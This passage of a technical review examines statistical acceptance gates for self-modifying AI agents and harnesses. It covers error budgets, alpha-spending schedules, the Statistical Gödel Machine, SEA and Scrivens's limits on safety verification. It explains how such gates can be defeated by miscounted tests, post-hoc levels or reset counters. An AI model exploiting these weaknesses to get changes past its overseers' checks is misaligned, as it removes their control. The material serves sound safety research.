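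The evidence that greedy acceptance lowers accuracy is even weaker. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points for the smallest model (standard deviation 3.0) and by 3.1 points for the middle one (standard deviation 7.0). Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in exploratory runs, but not in their preregistered experiments. Neither a gate calibrated on earlier data nor one that confirmed each winner on a separate half of the tasks produced better final accuracy than greedy acceptance. Greedy gates make many false acceptances, but these may lower the score only slightly.

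PACE is the work of one independent researcher, who used one family of small models and agents that could change only their instructions. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence from larger models. They gave SkillOpt a paired significance test and a heavier penalty for breaking tasks the agent could already solve, then tried it with four language models on five benchmarks. Final scores rose by an average of 8.73 points. Most of the gain came from the paired comparison and the penalty, and the significance test added 2.53 points.

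### Control of each decision and control of the whole run

ZayxShawn's guarantee applies to each candidate separately. Over 1,000 useless candidates, a level of 0.05 still allows up to 50 false acceptances on average. If each candidate has a 0.4 per cent chance of passing, as with 8 to 10 disagreements, the average falls to about four, but the chance of at least one false acceptance is still 98 per cent. A greedy gate with the 46 per cent error rate calculated earlier would accept about 460 of the 1,000.

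ZayxShawn acknowledges this limit but argues that a correction across rounds was unnecessary and too cautious, partly because it requires knowing the number of tests in advance. That is true when the error budget is divided equally, but not with the shrinking levels used by Wu and colleagues, which can continue indefinitely. ZayxShawn also cites an experiment with a method of online false-discovery-rate control, which adjusts the level from one test to the next. At a level of 0.01, this method missed the planted improvement, and with 20 test problems instead of 40, it gained 41 points where PACE gained about 57. But in the runs with no planted improvement, it accepted nothing, while PACE made its few false acceptances.

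The small number of test problems explains much of the caution. Dividing an error budget of 5 per cent equally among 1,000 tests would require each candidate to reach a wealth of 20,000, which takes 25 straight wins. The planted improvement of 57 points has an expected lead of only about 23 wins on 40 problems, so even that improvement would usually fail. On 100 problems, its expected lead would be 57 wins, and it would pass easily.

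Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of control in longer runs in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*. A language model adjusted a program that classifies types of forest, proposing up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. As a stand-in for PACE, they used a fixed-size paired test at a level of 0.05. To control the whole run, they divided that level equally among all possible tests. They ran each gate 30 times and checked the accepted changes on 50,000 separate examples.

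| Gate | Test examples | False acceptances in 30 runs | Accuracy gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, best candidate | 2,000 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Level 0.05 per candidate | 2,000 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Level divided over the run | 2,000 | 0 | 2.35 |
| Greedy, best candidate | 10,000 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Level 0.05 per candidate | 10,000 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Level divided over the run | 10,000 | 0 | 6.90 |

The results partly support ZayxShawn. A level of 0.05 per candidate would have allowed up to 80 false acceptances in a run of 1,600 useless candidates, but only about one occurred in every eight runs, probably because most useless candidates were clearly worse than the incumbent. Correcting for the whole run greatly reduced the gain with 2,000 examples, but by only a third of a point with 10,000. An operator with enough test data would therefore give up little for the stricter guarantee.

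Whether that guarantee is necessary depends on how much harm one bad change can do. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) treats an accepted change as irreversible and therefore tests changes against a fixed error budget for the whole run. But in the live software-repair experiments, Sengupta left out the gate for changes to the agent's surrounding software because the gate took too long to run.

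## How can one error budget cover an unlimited series of changes?

An operator who wants a guarantee for a whole chain sets an error budget, delta (δ), which is the highest acceptable probability of at least one false acceptance in the chain. Each test uses part of this budget. If the parts never add up to more than δ, the union bound keeps the total risk within the budget, even when the chain has no planned end. An alpha-spending schedule is a rule, fixed in advance, for dividing the budget.

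### Looks at one trial and tests in a chain

The idea of spending error probability comes from clinical trials, where it solves a related problem. Researchers often check a trial's results while patients are still joining, so they can stop early if a treatment clearly works. Each check is another chance for a useless treatment to seem effective. If researchers check five times at even intervals and test at the 0.05 level each time, about 14 per cent of trials of a useless treatment end in a false positive.

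In 1977 Pocock proposed using the same stricter level at every look, which comes to about 0.016 for five looks. O'Brien and Fleming (1979) chose levels that start extremely low and rise, from about 0.000005 at the first of five looks to 0.041 at the last. Stopping early then takes overwhelming evidence, but the final analysis is almost as sensitive as it would be without the earlier looks. Both plans require researchers to fix the number of looks beforehand, a requirement Lan and DeMets removed in 1983. Under their method, researchers choose a curve showing how much error probability they may have used by the time any given share of the data has arrived. At each look, they can use the amount by which the curve has risen since the previous one.

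Pocock's five levels add up to about 0.08, although the whole trial has a false positive rate of 0.05. The sum can exceed the overall rate because every look includes all the earlier data, so false positives at different looks tend to occur in the same trials. False acceptances in a chain of self-modifications overlap much less, because each test concerns a different candidate, ideally on fresh tasks. The levels should therefore add up to no more than δ.

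An agent may need both kinds of protection, since it can check one candidate's results repeatedly and also test many candidates. Wu and colleagues use an e-process to account for the repeated checks and a schedule of error levels to account for the number of candidates. The kth candidate has level αₖ, so it must reach a wealth of 1/αₖ to be accepted.

### Schedules that add up to delta

The Bonferroni correction gives each of K tests the level δ/K, which leaves nothing for test K + 1.

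An unlimited series needs shrinking levels, as in the schedule δ/[k(k + 1)] described earlier. After K tests, this schedule has used δ − δ/(K + 1), so some of the budget always remains. The schedule 6δ/(π²k²) relies on Euler's result that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6, so multiplying every term by 6δ/π² makes the total δ. Sengupta uses δ/[3.39 k ln²(k + 1)], where ln is the natural logarithm and the constant, approximately 3.39, makes the sum equal δ.

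The table compares the levels for a budget of 0.05.

| Schedule | Test 1 | Test 100 | Test 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ/K, with K = 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| δ/[k(k + 1)] | 0.025 | 0.0000050 | 0.000000050 |
| 6δ/(π²k²) | 0.030 | 0.0000030 | 0.000000030 |
| δ/[3.39 k ln²(k + 1)] | 0.031 | 0.0000069 | 0.00000031 |

All three unlimited schedules put at least half of the budget on the first test. Compared with equal division over 1,000 tests, δ/[k(k + 1)] is more lenient for the first 31 tests and stricter for the rest. At test 1,000, its level is about a thousand times lower than under equal division, so a candidate needs considerably more evidence to pass. An operator who can name a realistic maximum number of tests therefore has good reason to do so. For a known maximum K, Wu and colleagues also give the schedule δ/(kH), where H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/K. Early tests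 still get more of the budget, but with K at 1,000 the level falls only from 0.0067 at the first test to 0.0000067 at the last.

The constant in front of a schedule matters as much as its shape. Sengupta points out that using 2 instead of 3.39, which looks natural, makes the levels add up to about 1.69δ. An operator who believed the budget was 5 per cent would be allowing about 8.5 per cent.

### The theorem and its proof

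The theorem behind the Statistical Gödel Machine is the bound for adaptive agents given earlier. It assumes that a useless candidate passes test k with probability at most αₖ, whatever happened before, and that the levels add up to at most δ in every possible run, not just on average. Wu and colleagues prove as follows that the chance of any false acceptance is then at most δ:

1. Before test k, the gate fixes the candidate, the incumbent and the level. Whether the candidate is truly better is now settled, although nobody knows the answer.
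2. If the candidate is better, accepting it is not an error. If it is no better, it passes with probability at most αₖ. Given the history so far, the chance of a false acceptance at test k is therefore at most αₖ.
3. Different histories may lead to different levels. Averaged over all of them, the chance of a false acceptance at test k is at most the average value of αₖ.
4. By the union bound, the chance of a false acceptance anywhere is at most the sum of these averages, which equals the average of the sum. The sum never exceeds δ, so its average cannot either.

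The bound does not require the tests to be independent, so it holds even if an agent studies every earlier result to find the candidate most likely to be wrongly accepted, as long as the agent commits to that candidate before the new evidence arrives.

Wu and colleagues present the argument as a combination of established statistical tools. The difficulty lies in obtaining valid tests rather than in the mathematics. The theorem also does not guarantee progress, since a gate that rejects every change never makes a false acceptance.

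The guarantee also applies only to what the gate tested. Suppose an agent lowers the learning rate, trains a new copy of a model and finds that the copy does better on fresh images. This can justify adopting that copy, but not using the lower learning rate from then on, because another training run might turn out worse by chance. To certify the learning rate, the gate would have to compare repeated training runs.

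Changing the scores can cause a similar mismatch. If a candidate gains one point on three tasks and loses ten on a fourth, its average effect is −1.75 points. If the gate caps every gain and loss at one point, the average becomes +0.5. The gate could then correctly certify an improvement in the capped score even though the real score falls.

### How the accounts can go wrong

The gate that Wu and colleagues describe counts every test and permanently records each test's level before drawing any test tasks. The level does not go back into the budget, even if the candidate fails or the program crashes.

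The following calculations show why, assuming a budget of δ = 0.05, the schedule δ/[k(k + 1)] and independent tests of candidates that are all useless.

If the operator counts only accepted candidates, the level stays at 0.025 until a candidate passes. The chance of at least one false acceptance in 100 tests is then 92 per cent, although the record shows only one test counted against the budget at any time before the first acceptance.

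The budget gives no protection if the operator chooses levels after seeing the results. The operator could assign a level of zero to 99 unimpressive results and the whole 0.05 to one that happens to meet it. The levels would never total more than the budget, but at least one of the 100 candidates would qualify 99.4 per cent of the time.

The effect of resetting the counter is less obvious, because each stretch between resets looks correct on its own. If the program restarts the schedule after every ten tests, the chance of at least one false acceptance in 200 tests is about 60 per cent.

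Extending a test that has just failed also breaks the rules. If the gate was designed to check the results once, after a fixed number of tasks, adding more tasks means checking a second time, which the original error level does not cover. An e-process allows the gate to keep testing, but the operator has to choose it before the test begins.

### What the budget cost in simulated chains

Wu and colleagues measured both errors and lost improvements in simulations where they knew the true effect of each change. One simulation used Simpson's rule, which estimates the area under a curve by dividing it into intervals. The agent could choose among seven interval counts, from 8 to 64. It started at 16, and each candidate change proposed moving one or two places along the list. The score was the share of 36 curves whose area the agent estimated to within a set tolerance.

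The experiment covered 2,000 chains of 40 rounds at each of two tolerances. At a tolerance of 0.001, a gate that relied only on a quick screen of eight comparisons made at least one false acceptance in 76.5 per cent of chains. It finished with an average score of 75.8 per cent and used 320 comparisons per chain. Two other gates followed a successful screen with a confirmation test of up to 1,024 comparisons, one at a constant level of 0.05 and the other at levels of 0.05/[k(k + 1)]. Neither made any false acceptances in 2,000 chains. Confirmation therefore made a large difference in this task, but the shared budget had no visible effect on errors because the gate with a constant level also made none.

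The second simulation included many changes with no effect, which are harder to exclude. In its simplest form, 25% of candidates had a large gain, 20% gained 0.05, 30% had no effect and 25% lost 0.10. The large gain was 0.25 in some settings and 0.10 in others. In half of the settings, the probability of a large gain rose with the agent's score, so one improvement made further ones more likely. Each comparison produced +1 or −1, with an average equal to the candidate's true effect, and a confirmation test could use up to 512 comparisons.

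The table gives results from 2,000 chains per setting, each 40 rounds long. "Constant" means every test uses a level of 0.05, and "budget" means a total of 0.05 is split across the tests using the same schedule as before. The last three columns are averages per chain.

| Large gain | Its probability | Gate | Chains with a false acceptance | Chains with a harmful one | Improvements accepted | Final score | Comparisons |
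|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Fixed | Constant | 3.95% | 0.05% | 5.4 | 1.30 | 5,960 |
| 0.25 | Fixed | Budget | 0.15% | 0% | 5.0 | 1.25 | 7,135 |
| 0.25 | Rising | Constant | 3.35% | 0% | 7.5 | 1.85 | 5,969 |
| 0.25 | Rising | Budget | 0.20% | 0% | 7.1 | 1.77 | 7,689 |
| 0.10 | Fixed | Constant | 3.95% | 0.05% | 1.3 | 0.121 | 6,524 |
| 0.10 | Fixed | Budget | 0.15% | 0% | 0.3 | 0.031 | 6,737 |
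| 0.10 | Rising | Constant | 3.90% | 0.05% | 1.4 | 0.126 | 6,554 |
| 0.10 | Rising | Budget | 0.15% | 0% | 0.3 | 0.031 | 6,750 |

When the large gain was 0.25, the budget reduced the final score by about 4 per cent and required 20 to 29 per cent more comparisons. When it was 0.10, the budget removed about three quarters of the agent's improvement. The test was poorly suited to gains of this size, because its wealth tended to grow only for gains above about 0.1007. This does not explain the difference between the budget and the constant level, because both gates used the same test.

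The constant level produced the higher final score in all four settings. Almost every error that the budget prevented was the acceptance of a change with no effect. By using the budget, the operator therefore gave up some improvement for much better assurance that every accepted change had helped, but gained hardly any protection against decline. This tradeoff would be different if a rare harmful change could lower the score by far more than 0.10.

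The budget gates erred in at most 0.20 per cent of chains, although the budget allowed 5 per cent. They were much stricter than the operator had required, and some of the improvement they missed was due to this extra strictness.

We learn even less about the schedule from the two decisions on the ImageNet-100 image classifier described earlier. The accepted candidate led by more than 40 standard deviations, so it would have passed at any level in the table of schedules, including the one for test 1,000. The rejected candidate lost slightly more draws than it won, so it would have failed at any sensible level. Wu and colleagues describe this run as a demonstration that the procedure works on a trained model, not as a measurement of long-run error.

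### What changed after the October 2025 version

Wu and colleagues made stronger claims in the first version of the paper. They called their method the first statistical safety layer for recursive self-modification and reported accepted improvements on several learning tasks. In the revision, they no longer count some of those improvements as certified.

One example was a change of batch size, the number of images a model processes before each adjustment, on the image benchmark CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose by about 2.3 percentage points, and the first version reported a lower bound just above zero, so the gate accepted the change. The revision gives lower bounds of −80 or −66 points for the same comparison, depending on the number of training runs. The change may well have helped, but the evidence was far too weak to certify it. On a simulated lunar landing task, the average gain was 513 points,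 but the revised bounds on the raw score stay below zero even with all 19 pairs of runs.

The verdict on spending also changed from the first version, which presented "confirm-triggered harmonic spending" as a key innovation. Under this rule, a proposal uses error budget only if it passes a preliminary screen and reaches a confirmation test. Suppose that one proposal in five gets that far. By round 100 the agent has started 20 confirmation tests, so δ/[k(k + 1)] sets the next error level at roughly that of test 20, about 0.00012. If every round had used a level, the next one would be 0.000005, or 24 times lower.

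Any operator who numbers tests rather than rounds gets this saving. In the revision, Wu and colleagues describe the rule as ordinary spending indexed by actual tests and say it has no universal advantage in power. When they ran standard spending alongside their version, the results were identical on every measure.

The revision also drops the argument that permanent changes need a new kind of statistics. The first version contrasted self-modification with ordinary tests, claiming that mistakes in those tests do not persist. The revision accepts that the older methods apply equally well to lasting changes. It credits Feng and colleagues, whose 2021 work on updates to medical prediction models had already bounded the probability of even one bad approval over an unlimited period.

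### Earlier systems that tested their own changes

More than thirty years ago, researchers were building programs that tested and kept their own modifications. In *COMPOSER*, Gratch and DeJong (1992) worked on a planning program that learned rules for narrowing its search. A rule could save time by ruling out useless options, but checking whether the rule applied also took time. Some earlier learning methods made the planner up to ten times slower than it was at the start.

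COMPOSER added one rule at a time. As the planner worked through practice problems, the system estimated how much time each candidate rule would have saved and how much it would have added, without letting the rule affect the search. It adopted a rule only when a statistical test indicated a benefit at a chosen confidence level. If several rules qualified, it adopted the one with the greatest estimated benefit. It then discarded the statistics for all the others, because they described each rule's effect on the old planner and the new rule might have changed that effect.

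COMPOSER applied its error level to each rule separately. Gratch and DeJong acknowledged that testing many candidates and adopting the first to reach significance could raise the overall error rate above the chosen level, but they had not found this a serious problem in practice.

PALO (Probably Approximately Locally Optimal) used a stricter approach. Greiner, who developed it with colleagues, summarises it on the page *Learning Effective Performance Systems*. PALO also makes a series of small changes, testing each on sampled problems. The user chooses a tolerance ε and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, PALO ends with a system whose expected performance is within ε of a local optimum, meaning that no available single change would improve it much further. PIB, a related algorithm from the same year, produces database search strategies that are, with high probability,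 each better than the last.

According to Gratch and DeJong, PALO limits the sum of all errors along the sequence of changes, as an error budget does. They compared COMPOSER with their own version of PALO on three sets of planning problems, both at a 90 per cent confidence level. COMPOSER did better than every other method they tried. On one set it adopted nothing, which was the best result there, since two earlier methods had learned harmful rules. The PALO version adopted no rule on any set within the 100 practice problems allowed. They then ran it until it adopted its first rule or reached 10,000 problems.

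That result resembles the simulations with gains of 0.10, where the total budget also prevented most improvement. But PALO was also conservative because it used looser mathematical bounds and worst-case assumptions about selection among candidates, so the experiment cannot show how much of the delay came from limiting the total error.

High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas and colleagues published in 2015, extended the idea to policies, the rules by which a learning system chooses its actions. The method estimates a new policy's performance from records of older policies in use, so it can decide whether to accept the new policy without running it first. It accepts the policy only with strong evidence that its performance exceeds a minimum set by the user. Otherwise it can return "no solution found".

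The method already included an algorithm for repeated improvements, but Wu and colleagues caution that a guarantee for each improvement does not automatically cover the system's lifetime. For a lifetime guarantee, the operator would have to divide a fixed error budget among the updates, and the estimates would still depend on old records that cover the situations the new policy creates.

### SEA and the assumptions it leaves open

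SEA, an agent architecture Sengupta published in July 2026, builds an error budget into a software-repair agent. The underlying language model never changes, but the agent can propose edits to its strategy instructions, its step limit, and the point at which it must stop reading code and start editing.

The gate runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the candidate's gain, at the level the schedule assigns to that test. It then subtracts from this bound a penalty that grows with the difference between the two versions' reward distributions. The candidate passes if the result is above the negative of a small tolerance. If the tolerance is greater than zero, a slightly worse candidate can pass without counting as an error, so this guarantee would be weaker than one against false acceptance.

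The penalty addresses a problem that the Statistical Gödel Machine excludes by assumption. Changing an agent may also change the situations it meets. For example, an agent that starts editing earlier will see different test failures and produce different records for later training. A candidate could therefore do better than the incumbent on tasks the incumbent generates, but worse on tasks it generates itself.

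Sengupta does not prove that the error budget still holds when the agent creates its own proposals and shifts its own data. The individual statistical tools have published proofs, but whether they remain valid together under these conditions is an open question. The size of the penalty depends on how sensitive the data are to changes in the agent. The operator has to supply a value for this sensitivity, because Sengupta knows of no method with its own guarantee for estimating it during a run.

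Letting the agent choose its own candidates seems the less serious of these two difficulties, because the theorem of Wu and colleagues already allows for it. The theorem does not cover cases where adopting a candidate changes the distribution of tasks.

SEA's experiments provide little evidence about the budget. A round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for all the other scheduled components together, so Sengupta left the gate out of the full system. In a separate run where the gate was the only active component, it accepted no edits. The agent solved 36 of 52 tasks in that run, while a control run with the same configuration solved 29. Because the gate had changed nothing, the seven-task difference came from chance variation between runs. The full system solved 34 tasks, five more than the control, which is a smaller difference than the one due to chance.

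## Does an ever stricter test bring improvement to a halt?

With a budget of 0.05 and the schedule δ/[k(k + 1)], the first test has a level of 0.025 and the ten-thousandth a level of about one in two billion. Real improvements have to pass at those levels too, so whether a long chain stops accepting candidates depends largely on whether the gate can collect more evidence for later ones.

### What a stricter level costs

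For a test with a fixed number of fresh tasks, Wu and colleagues show that the following number is enough:

n = (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))².

Here β is the acceptable chance of missing an improvement of true size μ, so the power is 1 − β. The table uses a gain of two percentage points (μ = 0.02) and a power of 0.8.

| Test | Level | Tasks that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 51,000 |
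| 100 | 0.0000050 | 113,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.00000000050 | 174,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000000000000050 | 231,000 |

Between the first test and the ten-thousandth, the level αₖ falls by a factor of 50 million, but the number of tasks needed rises by a factor of only 3.4. This is because the chance of noise alone producing a given average lead shrinks exponentially as tasks are added. The number of tasks needed therefore depends on the logarithm of 1/αₖ, which for this schedule is about 3 + 2 ln k. PACE's betting rule behaves the same way. A candidate that never loses needs 10 wins to reach the wealth required at test 1, and 53 wins at test 10,000.

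The size of the improvement affects the number of tasks needed more than the strictness of the level does. Halving the gain from two points to one quadruples that number, a larger increase than tightening the level over 10,000 tests causes. If improvements shrink along the chain, their size will become a problem before the stricter level does.

The formula also overstates how many tasks are needed. It allows for the widest possible variation in scores, as if the two versions disagreed on every task, but a candidate and its incumbent usually get the same result on most tasks. In the earlier example, where the candidate alone solves 11 per cent of tasks and the incumbent alone solves 9 per cent, a normal approximation gives about 3,900 tasks at test 1 and 24,000 at test 10,000. All these figures assume fresh tasks for every test. Reusing one benchmark can make the number of tasks needed rise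 much faster.

### What happens when the evidence cannot grow

If every candidate gets the same number of tasks, a falling significance level eventually prevents real improvements from being accepted. Statisticians call this alpha-death. Wu and colleagues calculated how quickly it happens in their simulated chains, where a confirmation test could use at most 512 comparisons. The table gives the test's power to detect a true gain of 0.10.

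| Level | Test used in the simulations | Best possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.05 | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| Budget, test 1 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Budget, test 2 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| Budget, test 10 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Budget, test 40 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The last column comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Among all tests with a given level, the most powerful one accepts the results with the highest likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if the candidate is better than if it is not. In these simulations, that means accepting when enough of the 512 comparisons favour the candidate. No other analysis of the same comparisons can have power above 4 per cent at test 40. Wu and colleagues also tried a mixture of six bet sizes, some small enough to suit weak improvements, but its power at test 10 was only 1.7 per cent.

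Using about 1,900 comparisons instead of 512 would solve the problem, because the best test would then have the same power at test 40 as it has at test 1.

Wu and colleagues also prove that acceptances must stop altogether under certain conditions. Suppose every possible test result is at most C times as probable for a better candidate as for a useless one. The gate accepts a useless candidate with probability at most αₖ, so it accepts a better one with probability at most Cαₖ. If the levels αₖ add up to δ, the average number of acceptances over an endless chain is at most Cδ. Because this bound is finite, the acceptances eventually end with probability 1.

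The proof does not establish when improvement stops. For 512 comparisons, C can be as large as 2⁵¹², so the limit on the number of acceptances can have more than 150 digits. The proof also applies only while C stays fixed, so it does not cover a gate that gives later candidates more comparisons.

### Scrivens's impossibility theorem

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) claims more broadly that a gate of the usual statistical kind cannot both keep the total risk bounded and let improvements through indefinitely. The system proposes changes to its own parameters, and the gate labels each change safe or unsafe from measured features. A false acceptance here means accepting an unsafe change rather than one that is no better than the incumbent, but the mathematics is the same.

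Let αₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and let its power be the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires that, over an endless series of steps, the αₙ have a finite sum and the powers an infinite one. If every proposal were safe, the sum of the powers would be the average number of accepted changes, so a finite sum would mean that the system eventually stops changing.

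Scrivens mistakenly writes at one point that the first condition makes the system "almost surely safe". A finite sum only keeps the chance of an error-free run above zero. For example, levels of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, but independent tests of unsafe changes at those levels have only a 29 per cent chance of avoiding every error. Scrivens states the point correctly elsewhere in the paper.

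The proof that the two conditions conflict has four steps:

1. Let P⁺ be the distribution of the features for safe changes and P⁻ the distribution for unsafe ones. Scrivens assumes that they overlap, so that whatever features a safe change can show, an unsafe change can show too.
2. Let A be the set of feature values that the gate accepts. Then αₙ is the probability of A under P⁻. The power is the probability of A under P⁺, which equals the average of the likelihood ratio over unsafe changes, counting only those that fall in A.
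3. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, limits this quantity. For any number a greater than 1, the power is at most C × αₙ^(1 − 1/a). The constant C depends on a and on how much the distributions overlap, but not on the gate.
4. Suppose αₙ is at most c/nᵖ, with p greater than 1. The power at step n is then at most a constant divided by n^(p(1 − 1/a)). If a is greater than p/(p − 1), this exponent exceeds 1 and the powers have a finite sum. The argument needs C to be finite for such an a.

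In Scrivens's terms, normally distributed features have a separation of 1 when their averages for safe and unsafe changes are one standard deviation apart. With this separation and a = 3, C is about 2.72. At a level of one in a million, the inequality limits the power to 0.027 per cent, and the best possible gate reaches 0.0087 per cent.

The schedule δ/[k(k + 1)] falls roughly as 1/k², so the theorem applies to it. With a separation of 1 and a budget of 0.05, even the best gate would accept fewer than one change on average, however many safe proposals it received.

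Scrivens excludes from the theorem schedules that have a finite sum but fall very slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), the form Sengupta uses. Under such a schedule, with normally distributed features, the best gate would keep accepting changes forever, though more and more rarely. This does not contradict the proof by Wu and colleagues, because a fixed number of yes-or-no comparisons can provide only limited evidence, while a normally distributed measurement occasionally gives an extremely strong result.

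### The ceiling for a finite chain

A second theorem by Scrivens covers every schedule over a finite number of steps. If N tests share a total budget B, the average number of accepted changes is at most

N × (power at level B/N),

even when every proposal is safe. Equal division gives the highest total because raising a test's level brings diminishing returns in power. The table assumes a separation of 1. Scrivens calculated the column for a budget of 1, and the same formula gives the column for 0.05.

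| Steps | Most acceptances, budget 1 | Most acceptances, budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 18.3 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 32.7 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 54.8 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 87.2 | 7.6 |

Multiplying the number of steps by 10,000 raises the first ceiling less than tenfold. A budget of 1 is also very lax, since it permits an average of one false acceptance across a million unsafe proposals. At the stricter budget of 0.05, a system could test a million safe proposals and accept about eight of them.

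### What more evidence per step does to the ceiling

These ceilings are low because the gate receives the same small amount of information about every candidate. Scrivens does not calculate the effect of more information, but it follows from the formula. Averaging n independent measurements reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so a separation of 1 becomes √n.

In a chain of a million steps with a budget of 1, each test has a level of one in a million, so the gate must set its cut-off 4.75 standard deviations above the average for unsafe changes. Half of the safe changes would be above the cut-off if the separation were also 4.75. This takes 23 measurements per step, since 4.75² is about 22.6. Out of a million safe proposals, the gate would then accept slightly more than half, instead of the 87 it would accept with one measurement per step. In an endless chain, the number of measurements per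 step would need to grow only with the logarithm of the step number, and the gate could then satisfy both of Scrivens's conditions.

A test needs more measurements when each one carries less information. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, reports separations of 0.059 to 0.091 for neural networks controlling three simulated bodies. At those values, a test would need about 2,700 to 6,500 independent measurements per proposal for 50 per cent power over a million steps.

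The measurements would also have to be of a different kind. The classifiers in these experiments used the controller's parameters, such as the average size of its weights, and recomputing that average gives no new information. The gate would have to run the controller and record what it does. One of Scrivens's comparisons suggests that this helps. It tested three gates from research on safe reinforcement learning on 200 proposals, first with short simulations and then with full access to the safety check. With full access, two of the gates went from 17 and 54 false acceptances to zero and still accepted 37 and 78 safe changes, respectively. The third gate still made many errors.

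Scrivens also tested 18 classifiers on a small controller with 240 parameters, and all of them failed the two conditions. One was a deep network that labelled its training examples perfectly but still made 52 false acceptances on new ones. These failures establish that the chosen features contain very little information about safety. They are weak evidence about shrinking levels, because most of the classifiers kept a roughly constant error rate, and any gate with a constant error rate fails the first condition by definition.

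Extra measurements sometimes cannot help. If a change contains a flaw that only appears after a certain date, and no test simulates a later date, the safe and unsafe versions give identical results, so the separation is zero and stays zero when multiplied by √n. Extra measurements can reveal a rare fault, but many may be needed. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects one input in a million, a tester needs about three million random inputs.

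Errors shared by all the measurements set another limit. If a faulty scoring rule gives any two measurements a correlation of 0.05, an initial separation of 1 cannot rise above about 4.5, however many measurements the gate averages. Power at a significance level of one in a million would therefore stay below 50 per cent.

### Acceptance by sound verification

Scrivens proposes to avoid the ceiling with a sound verifier, meaning a gate that accepts a change only if it can prove the change safe. The example is a robot controller that must avoid obstacles:

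1. Start with a controller that completes a fixed list of journeys safely, and measure how closely it ever passes an obstacle. This distance is the margin, m.
2. Find a Lipschitz constant, L, which is a limit on how far the robot's path can move for each unit of change in the parameters.
3. Accept any new controller whose parameters are less than m/L away from the original. Its path moves by less than m, so it cannot reach an obstacle on those journeys.

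The gate accepts every controller within a ball around the original. If m and L are correct, the gate makes no false acceptances, so it has no error budget to use up and never needs to become stricter. In one experiment, checking the distance took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for a full simulation.

The ball rule, like a classifier, accepts or rejects a candidate based on its parameters. The theorem does not apply to it because the ball contains no unsafe controllers, which violates the assumption that safe and unsafe changes overlap. Scrivens presents this as a fundamental difference between classification and verification, but the advantage comes from knowing a region that is free of unsafe changes. The difficulty is finding one large enough to be useful.

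The comparison of acceptance rates also favours the verifier. Scrivens compares the ceiling of 87 acceptances per million proposals with roughly 500,000 for a verifier that accepts half. In the 240-parameter experiments, however, the classifiers received random changes about 30 times larger than those the ball rule received. When the ball rule received the larger changes, it accepted none. The rule also does not check whether a change helps, so a long run of acceptances may bring little improvement.

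An optimiser working inside a single ball improved the small controller's performance by about 3 per cent and used up 95 per cent of the available distance. To go further, Scrivens verified the best version found and built a new ball around it, repeating this ten times. Performance rose by about 10 per cent. With a simulated robot arm, the margin grew as the arm improved, so the balls became larger. With obstacles placed near the arm, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 in a representative run, and the balls became smaller. Progress almost stopped after the sixth ball, even though the verifier used no statistical test.

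### Where zero error is conditional

The guarantee depends on how reliable the Lipschitz constant is. Scrivens derives this constant mathematically for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters and calls their zero error rate unconditional, though it still covers only the listed journeys. The derived constants are very conservative, and for the largest controller the resulting ball is nearly 800 times smaller than the one estimated by trying random changes and adding a safety factor. The change sizes Scrivens reports as workable match the larger, estimated ball.

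Most of the chaining experiments used estimated constants, and in those the gate could make mistakes. In the experiment with obstacles near the arm, one of five runs produced 6 false acceptances in 400 checks.

All the constants for language models were estimates. Scrivens adjusted 147,456 parameters of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and defined a version as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value. All 50 versions sampled inside the ball were safe, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6 per cent. Of 100 versions sampled outside the ball, 92 were also safe, so the gate was rejecting many harmless changes.

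A larger experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, for 200 steps. The safety check used ten hostile prompts. The ball rule accepted 158 steps without running the check, and the model passed it on each of the other 42. With a more thorough check of 50 prompts, the ball rule accepted 151 steps without running it, but the model failed 20 of the other 49 checks and did not count as safe at the end.

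Scrivens takes the similar acceptance rates as evidence that the mechanism works with any safety check. They are also a warning, because the ball rule accepted almost as many steps under a check that the model often failed, and the final model was unsafe by that check. A proof about the distance between two versions is little use if the margin or the constant does not describe the behaviour that matters.

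### Too few good proposals

A chain can also stall while its gate is working perfectly, because nothing good reaches it. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study agents that change their harness, which is the instructions, code and tools around a fixed language model. They define reachability, P, as the probability that one attempt produces a change meeting set targets for improvement and for preserving existing performance. If the agent makes N independent attempts, the chance of adopting such a change is at most

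1 − (1 − P)ᴺ.

If P is one in a thousand, a batch of eight proposals has at most a 0.8 per cent chance of leading to a qualifying update, whatever gate is used. Reaching an even chance takes at least 693 proposals. P can also change as the chain advances. Cai and colleagues construct an example in which the chain ends without any false acceptance, because the first update is a real improvement but leaves an agent that can never produce another qualifying update.

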